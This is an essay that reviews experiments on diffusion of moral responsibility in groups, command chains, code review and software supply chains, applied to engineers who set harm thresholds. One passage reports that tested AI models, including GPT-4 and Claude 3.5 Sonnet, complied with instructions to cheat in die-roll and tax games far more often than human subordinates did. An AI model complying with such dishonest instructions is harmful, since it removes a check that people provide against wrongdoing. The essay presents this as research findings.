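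Most of the killing resulted from the rule that one member's agreement was enough. Even if people in groups had agreed no more often than people deciding alone, the chance that all eight members of a group would refuse would have been only 0.7%. An engineering firm that lets any one of eight reviewers approve a release has a similar problem, even if working in a group doesn't affect anyone's conscience.

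The rise in individual agreement is less certain, since a p-value of 0.04 is only modest evidence. But Falk and colleagues found a similar rise when participants chose between keeping 10 euros and letting 15 euros go to a charity for children with cancer. When deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where one person keeping the money cancelled the group's entire 120-euro donation, 58.3% kept it (p = 0.004), and none of the 15 groups donated anything.

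### Why refusing can seem pointless

A person is pivotal when their choice changes the outcome, given what the others choose. In the mouse groups, a participant was pivotal only if all seven others refused. Falk and colleagues model the decision of someone who cares only about consequences. The payment is worth 1, *c* is the moral cost of the eight deaths in the same units, and *p* is the person's estimated chance of being pivotal.

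1. If the person agrees, they gain 1 and the mice certainly die, for a total of 1 − *c*.
2. If the person refuses, they gain nothing, and the mice still die unless everyone else refuses too. The expected total is −(1 − *p*)*c*.
3. Agreeing is at least as good as refusing when 1 − *c* ≥ −(1 − *p*)*c*. This simplifies to *pc* ≤ 1, or *c* ≤ 1/*p*.

A person deciding alone is pivotal, so *p* is 1 and they agree only if the deaths matter to them no more than the 10 euros. In a group, their choice also depends on what they expect the others to do. If the seven others choose independently, *p* is the chance that any one of them refuses, raised to the seventh power.

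| Chance that each of the others refuses | Chance of being pivotal | Highest moral cost at which the person agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.48 | 2.1 times the payment |
| 0.54 | 0.013 | 75 times the payment |
| 0.414 | 0.002 | 480 times the payment |

The second row uses the share of people who refused when alone. Someone who expects others in the group to refuse at that rate would take 10 euros even if sparing the mice were worth 700 euros to them. The third row uses the share who refused in groups. Each person who gives in makes refusing look more futile to the rest, so a modest loss of confidence in colleagues can spread.

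In this calculation, a person bears the cost *c* whenever the mice die, whether they agreed or refused, so no one feels less guilty. An engineer who reasoned this way could approve a casualty threshold in a group and still find it as abhorrent as they would have found it alone. Falk and colleagues didn't ask participants how they felt later, so this is an implication of the model, not a finding.

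The participants' beliefs fit the model fairly well. Right after choosing, those in groups estimated the chance that all seven others had refused. The higher the estimate, the less likely a person was to have agreed (rank correlation −0.54). People who had just taken the money might have excused themselves by claiming that others took it too. To check for this, Falk and colleagues asked 87 uninvolved people to predict the results of the charity version. The average estimate from this group was close to the participants' average.

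Most people overestimated their own influence. In the charity groups, the true chance that one person's choice would decide the outcome was about 0.2%. When Falk and colleagues unexpectedly repeated the task after telling groups that their donation was gone, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points. Repetition made almost no difference among people deciding alone. An engineer who has watched managers overrule several objections might also conclude that objecting has little effect, and stop.

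Falk and colleagues estimate that 13.6% of participants would refuse regardless of what they expected others to do. Of those who were certain their own choice would not affect the outcome, 17.9% still refused, although some may have misunderstood the task. When one person's agreement is enough to kill the mice, even participants who always refuse cannot save them unless everyone else in their group also refuses.

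Smaller groups are less predictable. With the same estimates, the model has only one equilibrium for groups of eight, in which almost everyone who weighs consequences agrees. For groups of three, it has three equilibria, in which 14.0%, 65.6% or 85.5% of people agree. The same three engineers could therefore get used to mostly refusing or mostly agreeing, depending on what they expected of each other.

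### "Someone else would do it"

Falk and colleagues call this reasoning replacement logic. People use it to excuse a harmful act by saying that someone else would have done it anyway. For example, each member of a firing squad knows that the others will shoot. Some squads also randomly issue one gun with a blank cartridge so that nobody can be sure of having killed. Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for his part in the Enron fraud, said that the company would have found another chief financial officer, "but that doesn't excuse it".

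In the charity groups, the excuse was true for everyone who used it. At least two people in every group kept the money, so no individual could have saved a donation by choosing differently. Together, the people who kept the money destroyed donations worth 1,800 euros.

Knowing what others have already done makes the excuse stronger. In another version of the charity experiment, 240 people in groups of eight chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Of those who went first, 43.3% kept the money, which is close to the rate among people deciding alone. But once anyone had destroyed the donation by keeping the money, all but 8 of the 153 people who chose later did the same. When the groups repeated the task, 76.7% of those who went first kept the money.

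A more sophisticated form of the argument is that a replacement would do the job worse. In 2016, Boris Johnson, then the British foreign secretary, defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other countries would supply the weapons with less respect for humanitarian law. An engineer could likewise argue that a less careful colleague would set a looser casualty limit. The experiments can't test this defence because every agreement had the same effect, whereas a replacement engineer might choose a different number. Falk and colleagues suspect that such claims are often excuses. An engineer who makes one should at least be able to say who the replacement would be and what number they would choose.

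### Voting and shared guilt

Group decisions don't always make people more selfish. Cozzolino (2023), in *Voting and (im)moral behavior*, interviewed the behavioural economist Kajsa Hansson, whose team ran three experiments comparing voters with people who decided alone. In the first, participants could keep a sum of money or donate it, and 21.4% of those who voted in groups of 49 under majority rule chose the money, compared with 21.1% of those who decided alone. In the second, participants could take money from a charity's donation. Voters in groups of five chose to take it 44% of the time and lone deciders 51% of the time, so voting made people slightly less selfish. In the third, the group's decision was the median of its members' proposals, and voting had no detectable effect. Participants' beliefs about whether their vote would be decisive didn't predict their choices.

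Hansson suggests that voting may lead people to think about the common good. Another possible explanation, which Hansson's team did not test, comes from the pivotality model. In the mouse experiment, refusing always cost 10 euros. But someone who votes against taking a charity's money still receives a share if the majority votes to take it, so both the gain and the harm depend on whether the vote is decisive. Voting to take the money is worth *p*(1 − *c*). This is positive whenever *c* is below 1, however small *p* is, so a voter who is unlikely to be pivotal has no extra reason to be selfish.

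Engineers could face either kind of incentive. A reviewer whose manager rewards cooperative staff loses something by refusing, even if the release goes ahead, and is in much the same position as a participant in the mouse experiment. A reviewer who gets the same bonus as everyone else when the product ships is closer to Hansson's voters. If the model is right, rewarding individual approvals makes the replacement argument more tempting.

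These experiments don't show whether guilt itself shrinks when people share it. Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021), in *Moral transgressions by groups*, point out that the people in Falk and colleagues' groups faced different financial incentives from those deciding alone. They recruited 4,680 Americans online, put them in groups of three, and had them vote on taking $1.50 from a charity for critically ill children. Taking the money required one, two or three votes.

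Feess and colleagues asked some participants how they would vote if theirs were the deciding vote, to separate guilt from futility. When one yes vote was enough and both others had voted no, 49% would take the money. When two were needed and one other person had voted yes, 63% would. When all three had to vote yes and both others had, 78% would. Refusing would have saved the donation in every case, so futility cannot explain the increase.

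In another version, random votes replaced the other members' votes in the decision, although participants still considered what those members wanted. The shares were then 50%, 57% and 67%, so the increase was a little over half as large. Feess and colleagues conclude that people take comfort both from their group's agreement and from knowing that the others could have stopped the act. But each person stood to gain only 50 cents, and people may find guilt over a small theft easier to share than guilt over a death.

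### When any reviewer can stop a release

If a company requires approval from every reviewer, any one of them can block a casualty threshold or a ranking formula, so nobody can say that the release would have gone ahead without their approval. But each reviewer may expect someone else to object. Falk and colleagues did not test this rule, so applying their reasoning to it is an inference.

When every reviewer must approve a release, staying silent leads to harm only if everyone else stays silent too. A reviewer who weighs consequences will object if the moral seriousness of the harm, multiplied by the chance that nobody else will object, outweighs the drawbacks of speaking up, such as delay, an argument or a reputation for being difficult. Reviewers who trust their colleagues to object are therefore tempted to stay silent. If one approval is enough to release the software, reviewers are tempted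 to give in when they expect a colleague to approve it anyway.

In *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, Campos-Mercade (2020) presents a general model of situations, such as whistleblowing, in which one person can prevent harm alone by making a personal sacrifice. In an invented application, conscientious reviewers think the harm is four times as bad as what they would suffer by objecting, and the other reviewers never object. All the reviewers know how common conscientious reviewers are, but they can't coordinate.

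| Share of reviewers who are conscientious | Chance of an objection with one reviewer | Chance of an objection with eight reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 79% |
| 95% | 95% | 79% |

Adding reviewers could make a review less reliable at a firm where conscientious reviewers are common, because each too often leaves the objection to somebody else. Where they are rare, a larger group is more likely to include one, and that reviewer knows not to count on the others.

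Campos-Mercade found the same pattern in a laboratory. People who had paid to help a stranger when alone were less likely to pay in a group drawn mostly from others who had paid than in one drawn mostly from people who had not. Campos-Mercade also reanalysed 80 bystander experiments from Fischer and colleagues' review. The victim was more likely to get help from a group in 48 of them and from a lone bystander in 32. Help tended to be more likely from a lone bystander when more than about 80% of people would help on their own.

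A veto may also make each reviewer less careful. *The impact of voting rules and communication in groups* (2018), an unpublished draft with some inconsistent figures, reports an experiment in which 186 people decided whether to take money from a charity. When both members of a pair had to agree, so that either could block the decision, 78.5% voted to take the money, compared with 50.5% when chance settled disagreements and 57% when people decided alone. Pairs also ended up taking the money more often when each member had a veto.

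Feess and colleagues' much larger experiment is more encouraging about vetoes. When all three members voted at the same time, the share who voted to take the money rose from 67% when one vote was enough to 79% when all three were needed. If the votes were independent, about 96% of groups would take the money when one vote was enough, but only 49% when the vote had to be unanimous. Requiring unanimity would therefore still prevent about half the harm, even though it made individuals more willing to do wrong. This is a good reason to give safety reviewers a veto, as long as the company doesn't assume that eight signatures mean eight careful checks.

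### Code review at Meta and Mozilla

Studies of code review, in which programmers check each other's changes, provide some evidence from working engineers. At Meta, a programmer can ask a whole team for a review without naming anyone. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) suspected that this was causing a bystander effect. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* describes their randomised trial with 12,500 programmers, in which Meta's software named one suitable reviewer for changes that had gone only to a team. Time in review fell by 11.6%, and the researchers found no sign that reviewers rushed.

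*Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,318 changes to Mozilla's Firefox browser. Sending the initial review request only to a group, rather than to named individuals, was associated with 30% lower odds that the change later broke something that had worked. Reviews took about the same time. Both kinds of request led to an average of 1.16 completed reviews per change, so usually one person in the group did the review. Kucera and colleagues suggest that reviewers who choose a change themselves may be more effective than those its author picks.

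The evidence from Meta is stronger because the trial was randomised, while teams at Mozilla chose how to request reviews and may have differed in other ways. But Meta's trial was mainly about speed, and neither study looked at moral objections. Colleagues who would probably thank a reviewer for finding a bug may resent one who objects to a casualty threshold and holds up a contract.

### Professional duty and later regret

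The people in Falk and colleagues' experiments were mostly students who made one or two choices and had no professional duty to protect mice or donations. Engineers work with the same colleagues for years and may have to sign their names to decisions. They can also explain their objections and persuade others, which the mouse groups could not do. In the 2018 draft, letting pairs chat for three minutes narrowed the gap between the two voting rules, perhaps because it is harder to hide behind a partner's veto after discussing the decision. A strong sense of duty might also make more than 13.6% of engineers refuse regardless of what others do. But engineers approve releases repeatedly, and repetition made the charity groups more selfish.

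Zein, Bahrami and Hertwig (2019) argue in *Shared responsibility in collective decisions* that people choose to decide in groups partly because this reduces regret, punishment and stress. An engineer who approved a threshold with seven colleagues might therefore suffer less after a death than one who chose it alone.

The approval rule could affect how long that protection lasts. If several people approved a release that needed only one approval, each can truthfully say that refusing would have changed nothing. But if it needed all eight signatures, an investigator can truthfully tell every reviewer that their refusal alone would have stopped it. A reviewer who stayed silent because seven others were checking may find that hard to live with.

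## Acting through subordinates and machines

A commander sets a casualty limit, an engineer writes it into targeting software, an operator switches the software on, and the software clears a strike. The engineer's role can change from one line of code to the next. An engineer who enters a limit of five because the commander chose five is passing on an order, but one who has the program compare that limit with the low end of its casualty estimate, so that more strikes go through, is closer to giving an order. Psychologists have compared these roles mostly by asking people to send electric shocks. Other researchers have studied what people ask machine subordinates to do, and whom others blame when the machines fail.

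### Milgram's participants who did not press the switch

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University to give another person increasingly strong shocks during a supposed learning experiment. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reported that 26 of 40 people went on to press the highest switch. Milgram eventually ran 23 versions of the experiment, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the results of 21 of them. Five of the versions show how much the participant's role mattered.

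| What the participant did | Continued to the maximum shock |
|---|---|
| Gave the shocks and heard the victim cry out in another room | 25 of 40 |
| Gave the shocks in the same room as the victim | 16 of 40 |
| Held the victim's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Read out the questions while someone else gave the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Gave the shocks and chose their strength without directions | 1 of 40 |

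In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell as participants came closer to the victim and was highest when somebody else pressed the switch. Removing the orders had a larger effect. When participants could choose the voltage themselves, almost none went to the maximum. An engineer who copies a commander's limit into the code resembles the participant who read out the questions while somebody else gave the shocks. An engineer who decides how to treat an uncertain estimate has some of the freedom of the participant who chose the voltage. The same engineer might therefore comply with the limit but be cautious with the estimate.

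Only one version of Milgram's obedience experiment tested the indirect role, and its participants read out questions rather than passing on an order. In 1974, Kilham and Mann compared "transmitters", who relayed the order to give a shock, with "executants", who carried it out, and found more obedience among the transmitters. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) cites both experiments as evidence that people in the middle of a chain are especially willing to go along with harm.

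Milgram's results call for caution because, as Haslam and colleagues point out, many participants seem to have doubted that the set-up was real, and the experimenter often departed from the script to press people to continue. Researchers also disagree about whether "obedience" is the right word. According to the University of Queensland (2014), the psychologist Alex Haslam thinks that people in such experiments harm others because they believe they are contributing to something worthwhile. On that account, an engineer who thinks automated cars will save many lives overall could accept a troubling weight without feeling pushed into it.

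### Shocks sent through a person or a robot

In their 2022 experiments, Caspar and colleagues had pairs of participants take turns as the victim of real, mildly painful shocks. The other participant sat at a screen and pressed one of two buttons to tell an agent whether to deliver a shock. As a "commander", this person chose freely, and as an "intermediary", they relayed the experimenter's instruction. The agent was either a human assistant or a simple mechanical device that pressed a button. The person at the screen earned five euro cents for each shock and saw the victim's hand twitch on a video feed.

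The first experiment used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The researchers compared activity when participants saw a shock with activity when they saw none. The difference shows how strongly the brain responds to another person's pain, which the researchers treated as a sign of empathy. Nobody in this experiment delivered a shock directly, so the researchers used scans of direct agents from one of their earlier studies, which had a matching design.

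Brain activity did not differ significantly between commanders and intermediaries. Both showed less activity than direct agents in some regions linked to empathy and social perception, at least when a human carried out the order. Caspar and colleagues describe activity in the two roles as "equally low", but the evidence is thin. They had usable scans from only 23 people, enough to reliably detect only large differences between the roles. When they looked for a brain-wide pattern associated with seeing someone in pain, only intermediaries differed clearly from agents who had chosen freely. They also excluded 12 of the original 40 participants because those people had sent too few shocks to analyse. The scans are therefore little guide to the people most reluctant to cause pain, who may be most like an engineer troubled by a casualty threshold.

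A second experiment, with 48 people, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. A brain wave called the P3 grows larger about 0.4 seconds after a person sees somebody receive a painful shock. This increase was greater when participants commanded the robot than when they commanded the human. They also rated themselves 86% responsible with the robot and 76% with the human, although the ratings in the first experiment had been almost identical. In a third experiment, where a robot always carried out the order, the P3 response was about twice as large in commanders as in intermediaries.

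Caspar and colleagues suggest that people can shift responsibility onto another human but not onto a device with no intentions of its own. If so, an engineer who hands the final act to a machine might feel more responsible than one who hands it to a soldier or a doctor. But the laboratory device was very simple and followed orders exactly while the participant watched. People may find it easier to blame an automated car that seems to make its own decisions. The stronger response also did not lead commanders to order fewer shocks. In the second experiment, they ordered an average of 22.5 out of a possible 60 through the human and 22.6 through the robot.

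The intermediaries could have spared the victim, because the agent always followed the button they pressed. In each of the first two experiments, ten people admitted refusing to pass on some of the orders to shock. In the pivotality model's terms, an intermediary was always pivotal, so futility can't explain why intermediaries rated themselves only 56% responsible. They apparently felt less responsible because someone else had made the decision. An engineer who enters a number that management chose could feel the same way, even if refusing would have stopped the release.

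### Whether responsibility passes to the person giving orders

If people feel less responsible when they obey, the person giving the orders might compensate by feeling more responsible. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) tested this with groups of three women who took turns as commander, agent and victim. In one condition the agent decided whether to give a shock while the commander watched, and in the other the commander decided and the agent obeyed.

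The researchers wanted to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects. People asked about this directly may give the answer that sounds best, so the researchers used an illusion called intentional binding. When someone presses a key voluntarily and a tone follows, the gap seems shorter than when the movement is involuntary, as when a magnetic pulse to the brain moves the finger. In the experiment, a tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after the agent pressed the key, and the agent and the commander each estimated the gap, with shorter estimates implying a stronger sense of agency.

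Agents estimated the delay at an average of 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 when they obeyed. Commanders estimated 477 milliseconds when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched. By this measure, commanders did not gain the sense of agency that agents lost. In a second experiment, commanders gave orders by pressing a key and judged the delay from their own key press, but their estimates still did not depend on whether the agent had to obey.

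What people said about their responsibility was quite different. The table combines their average ratings with those from the first two experiments in 2022.

| Role | 2018, first experiment | 2018, second experiment | 2022, first experiment | 2022, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose and pressed the key | 89% | 83% | – | – |
| Chose, and a person carried it out | 82% | 90% | 81% | 76% |
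| Chose, and a robot carried it out | – | – | 82% | 86% |
| Relayed someone else's choice | – | – | 56% | 56% |
| Pressed the key under orders | 41% | 37% | – | – |

Across all four experiments, people who made the decision rated themselves highly responsible whether or not they carried it out. People who acted on someone else's decision gave themselves low ratings, and pressing the key themselves did not raise those ratings. This evidence suggests that an engineer who picks a crash weight will feel responsible for it even though a car acts on it.

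In one condition of the second experiment in 2018, the commander's key press produced the intended order only half the time, at random, and commanders' ratings fell from 90% to 64%. An engineer who trains a system on examples and cannot be sure what it will do might likewise feel less responsible than one who writes a rule. But unlike the commanders, who could do nothing about the randomness, the engineer could have tested the system before releasing it.

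It is unclear whether giving orders makes people harsher. In the first experiment, participants chose slightly more shocks as commanders than as agents, 31.6 against 29.2 out of 60. In the second, they chose more as agents, 36.3 against 31.3. Caspar and colleagues think the difference lay in what the victim knew. In the first experiment everyone could see who had decided, but in the second the victim couldn't tell whether the agent was following an order or acting freely, so agents could pass off their own choices as orders. They proposed this explanation only after seeing the results. If it is right, keeping a record of who chose each threshold might make engineers more careful, because nobody could pretend that someone else had chosen it.

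### Training people to take responsibility

In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) tested whether life in a hierarchy changes these reactions by giving a similar shock task to men in the Belgian military and to civilian students. As expected, the civilians estimated shorter gaps when they chose freely than when they obeyed. First-year officer cadets gave similar, relatively long estimates in both conditions. The researchers suggest that for people who regularly take orders, acting freely may come to resemble obeying.

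A second experiment compared first-year cadets with privates and with senior cadets, who had about five years of officer training. The senior cadets showed the same pattern as civilians, but the privates, who had served about as long, did not. Caspar and colleagues think training officers to answer for their decisions may restore their sense of agency. This is encouraging for engineering firms, which could train people to take responsibility for the numbers they approve.

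The evidence for it is only suggestive. The researchers tested each person once, so they couldn't observe anyone changing. When participants chose freely, the senior cadets' estimates differed significantly from the privates' but not from the first-year cadets' (p = 0.078), and the privates also had much less education. The researchers checked whether cadets with a weak sense of agency had dropped out, and found that the first-year cadets who later left had shown a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed. If the same thing happens in engineering, a firm might lose the people who feel most responsible for its products.

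Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain* describes a 2025 experiment in which Axel Cleeremans, who also worked on the earlier studies, and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians. Time estimates implied a weaker sense of agency under orders in both groups, and the scans showed no reliable difference between the groups. Cleeremans concludes that people's everyday environment has little influence on how the brain handles moral decisions. A study of 43 people is weak evidence for this, because it could easily miss a moderate difference. Cleeremans also notes that these cadets were training to take responsibility, so people of lower rank might have responded differently.

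### How well time estimates capture felt responsibility

In 2018, commanders said they were highly responsible, but their time estimates were no different from those of someone watching. Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders gave high ratings partly to appear responsible, because they knew they ought to feel that way. It is at least as plausible that the ratings were sincere and the time estimates mainly reflect control over a movement, since a person can feel responsible for a death without having made any movement. In their 2022 paper, Caspar and colleagues distinguish agency, which concerns the action, from responsibility, which concerns its outcome.

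The studies' results also conflict. In the 2022 study, commanders rated themselves far more responsible than intermediaries did, but the two roles produced similar time estimates. In the 2025 study, estimates differed between commanders who chose freely and those who followed orders. Some of this inconsistency may be noise, since only 28 of the 48 participants in 2022 gave usable estimates.

In the 2022 study, commanders who gave longer time estimates, which imply a weaker sense of agency, tended to order more shocks (correlation 0.44). Those who rated themselves more responsible tended to order fewer (−0.39). Neither correlation shows that feeling responsible made people order fewer shocks, because someone who has just ordered many also has a motive to feel less responsible for them.

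A more basic limitation for engineers is that the method stops working when the outcome comes more than about four seconds after the action, and the outcome of a crash weight may come years after they set it. Researchers would instead have to ask engineers how responsible they feel, and allow for the possibility that some will give the answer that sounds respectable.

The shock experiments provide little evidence about guilt. In the first 2018 experiment, participants rated how bad they felt about the shocks on a scale from −3 to 3. The averages were 0.5 as agents and 0.8 as commanders, and the difference was not significant. Everyone had agreed to take part and would take a turn as the victim, so they had little to feel guilty about. Still, the result gives no sign that acting through someone else made people feel less guilty.

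### Rules, examples and goals

An engineer can give a machine detailed instructions or very loose ones. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether the level of detail affects how much wrongdoing people ask for. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program report them and instructed it in one of three ways. The first experiment had 597 participants. The second had 801 and let people choose whether to delegate, with similar results.

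| How the rolls were reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By the participant | Entered each number | About 95% |
| By a program following rules | Stated what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| By a program trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports, from honest to always reporting six | About 50% |
| By a program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

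Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the cheating. To lie with a rule, a participant had to write that a roll of one should count as, say, a six. Someone who turned the dial towards profit wanted the same result but could leave the method to the machine. Participants who chose a set of examples could also avoid being explicit, because they saw only half of the reports in each set. The researchers compare them to programmers, who rarely inspect all of their training data.

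The same difference exists in car design. An engineer who gives pedestrians a weight of 1.0 or 1.5 has to look at the number and may have to defend it. An engineer who tells a learning system to minimise the company's expected injury claims has also set a tradeoff, but may never notice it. That tradeoff might give more weight to people with high incomes, because their claims cost more. A vague goal could therefore make engineers less careful, though they would be just as responsible for the tradeoff.

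The size of the effect is less certain than it appears in the table. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so about 14% of people would have counted as honest if they had set it at random. A participant who stopped one notch short of full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. Köbis and colleagues partly address this by showing that their main findings also hold when they analyse the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories.

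Even among people who wrote explicit rules, about a quarter cheated, compared with 5% of those who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected. This seems to conflict with de Melo and colleagues' finding that programming a car in advance made people more cooperative. The findings may differ because people are about as tempted by a few extra cents when writing a rule as when reporting a roll, but are most tempted by air conditioning during the drive.

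Participants could earn at most 60 cents, and a false report of a die roll hurts nobody in particular. People might examine a vague goal much more carefully if they knew it could lead to someone's death. A crash weight also has no honest setting, because every value puts someone at risk. A vague goal therefore hides a difficult choice from an engineer, though not necessarily a selfish one.

### Subordinates who can refuse

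Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, some for a human and some for an AI model. In the die-roll task, people did not request significantly more cheating from machines than from humans. In a tax game where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, people wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and humans to declare 85.0%, a small difference. This fits the shock experiments, where commanders ordered almost as many shocks through a person as through a robot. How clearly people had to state the wrongdoing mattered much more than whether a human or a machine would carry it out.

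When told to cheat as much as possible, human subordinates did so only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though they lost money by refusing. The AI models complied about 60% of the time in the tax game and 95% in the die-roll task. Companies have since replaced the models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the exact rates are out of date. Adding a strict ban on the specific kind of lie to the end of the instructions reduced the models' compliance the most.

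In a human chain of command, a bad order has to get past everyone who relays it, and some of them will object. Crash software that multiplies risks by weights can't object, so when it replaces those people, the engineer may be one of the last who can stop the order. An engineer who understands this has a reason to take more care than an intermediary would, but the ratings in the shock experiments suggest that people who relay a decision don't naturally see their position that way.

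### Avoiding punishment by delegating

People who act through machines may also expect others to blame them less. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether others do. At a German university, 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles. Each then decided whether another participant's bonus would depend on the decision-maker's own answers or on a substitute's. The substitute was another person for some participants and an algorithm for the rest. The algorithm made as many mistakes as the people in the room. If a randomly chosen answer was wrong, the other participant lost the bonus. Before learning what had happened, participants stated how much they would raise or cut the decision-maker's pay in each possible case, by up to four euros.

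After a good result, delegating made no significant difference to the decision-maker's reward. After a bad one, people who had relied on an algorithm received an average of €1.30, compared with €0.85 for people in the same group who had relied on their own work (p = 0.041). Delegating to a human brought no such benefit, with averages of €0.83 and €0.73. The "punishment" was a smaller reward, since most people were generous even after a failure.

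Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment. The evidence is modest, because the p-value is close to the usual cut-off and they did not report a direct test of whether delegating to a machine helped more than delegating to a human. Participants did not seem to anticipate this benefit, since 56% of those offered the algorithm delegated, not significantly more than the 46% of those offered a human. People delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

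People showed no such leniency in Chen and Xie's mine-train survey, where they judged engineers somewhat more strictly than a repairman who made the same choice. Those engineers had deliberately programmed a robot to let one miner die, whereas the decision-makers in Germany had only chosen to use an algorithm that somebody else had written, and its failures were mistakes. A hospital manager who buys a ranking program may therefore find it easier to escape blame than the engineer who wrote the formula.

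## How software organisations divide responsibility

A ranking formula seldom has a single author. One team cleans the patient records, another estimates each patient's chance of survival, a third turns the estimates into scores, and a fourth builds the screen that the doctor reads. The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome that many people contributed to. Unlike diffusion of responsibility, which concerns what people feel, it can arise regardless of their feelings. All four teams might feel guilty about a patient's death, and an investigator might still not be able to tell which of them caused it.

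Dividing the work differs from sharing a decision. Eight reviewers who sign off on a casualty threshold all see the number, but people who each build one part of a system may never see it.

Since the 1970s, programmers have divided large systems into modules, which are self-contained parts that exchange data through agreed interfaces. Programmers deliberately hide each module's inner workings so that other teams can use it without studying them. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, argue that this practice also trains engineers to disregard anything beyond the interface, even people the system could harm.

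Two sensible teams can build a tradeoff into a system without either of them choosing it. In an invented example, one team writes a module that estimates how many civilians a strike would kill, and has it return the middle estimate because the customer asked for accuracy. A second team writes the module that compares this figure with the commander's limit. That team adds no safety margin because it assumes the figure is already cautious. If the limit is five and the estimates run from three to eight with a middle value of four, the strike goes ahead despite a real chance of killing more than five people.

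Small errors can also add up without any team missing its target. Suppose five teams each build one module, the modules run in sequence, and each fails in 1% of cases, the most its specification allows. If the failures are independent and any one spoils the result, the whole system fails in 4.9% of cases. All five teams can honestly report success, and no one is responsible for the total unless the company assigns that responsibility.

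### A pedestrian detector from the laboratory to the road

Widder and Nafus trace how software that spots intruders at a power plant might be built. University researchers publish a method, and open-source developers use it to make a free model trained on general images. A contractor then retrains the model to work with the plant's equipment, and the plant's staff may adapt it further.

A carmaker could use the same free model to detect pedestrians. The model gives each object a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a person, and the car brakes if the score is above a cut-off. Suppose with a cut-off of 0.5, the car misses 2 in every 1,000 pedestrians in its path and makes 10 needless emergency stops per million kilometres. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 halves the misses but triples the needless stops, some of which cause rear-end collisions. The cut-off therefore affects how risk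 is divided between pedestrians and people in cars, but the researcher who first set it to 0.5 may have chosen that number only because it is halfway between 0 and 1.

| Person | What they probably know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | How accurate the method is on a standard set of images | The method and the original cut-off |
| Open-source developer | The problems that users report, but not who most users are | The default cut-off, the documentation and the licence |
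| Carmaker's engineer | The cameras, the test roads and the misses in testing | The training images and the cut-off |
| Manager who approves the release | Summary safety figures | The release date and the testing budget |
| Fleet operator | Where crashes happen | Where and when the cars run |

The carmaker's engineer has the weakest excuse for ignoring the tradeoff, because they understand it best and can change it. But a default value can easily look like a technical detail that somebody else has already settled. The fleet operator learns about deaths first but cannot change the cut-off.

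The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed believed they gained control over a system's effects as it came closer to a particular use. That is mostly true of the cut-off, but people early in the chain have broader influence. If a hundred companies keep the default, the open-source developer has set the tradeoff for all of them.

A supplier can also change a component after everyone else has finished testing. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital where one company's software transcribes doctors' dictation into electronic patient records run by a second company. A third company's model reads the records and estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The dictation company then releases an update that works better overall but mishears a few medical terms when doctors have certain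 accents. The sepsis estimates become less accurate at some hospitals, and doctors respond less to patients in danger.

The dictation company's engineers may not know that their update affects a sepsis model. The sepsis company's engineers may not know that another company's dictation software feeds their model, so they could search their own code for the fault and find nothing. The records company deals with everyone involved, but its priority is to avoid liability. The hospital can stop using a product but cannot repair it. Hopkins and colleagues call this a "nobody's fault" environment, because each company can plausibly blame another.

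If one company owned the whole chain, it could find and fix the fault more easily, but it would have little incentive to admit the mistake or compensate anyone. If many small companies competed, the hospital could switch to another sepsis model, but the new one might rely on the same faulty dictation. Hopkins and colleagues invented this case without interviewing engineers. It illustrates how knowledge can be lost, but not how often this happens or how the people involved would feel.

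### Engineers who expect someone else to prevent the harm

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who work on AI. They found participants through public email addresses, their own contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals from earlier participants. All but one of the participants were men, and the group spanned four continents. It included employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven open-source contributors.

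Participants consistently acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but thought preventing it was the job of somebody else, almost always someone outside their own team. One compared his work to making the machinery that makes pipe. If a customer turned the pipe into gun barrels, he did not know how he could prevent the harm, "because I didn't make the gun".

The comparison is partly fair, since a toolmaker cannot supervise every customer. But software developers have options that a machinery manufacturer may lack. Another participant's team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn face detection (finding a face in a picture) into face recognition (identifying the person). A determined customer could still have made the change, but with more work. Engineers who ask only whether they can prevent a harm completely will overlook measures like this.

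A participant in Widder and Nafus's study who built demonstrations of machine translation did not think dealing with bias was his job. He expected the next engineer to know about the problem, and he held the client who deployed the service ultimately responsible. Widder and Nafus thought he was sincerely describing how the work was organised, not making excuses. If so, he had no guilt to suppress, and a belief like his might protect an engineer well against guilt until an accident disproved it.

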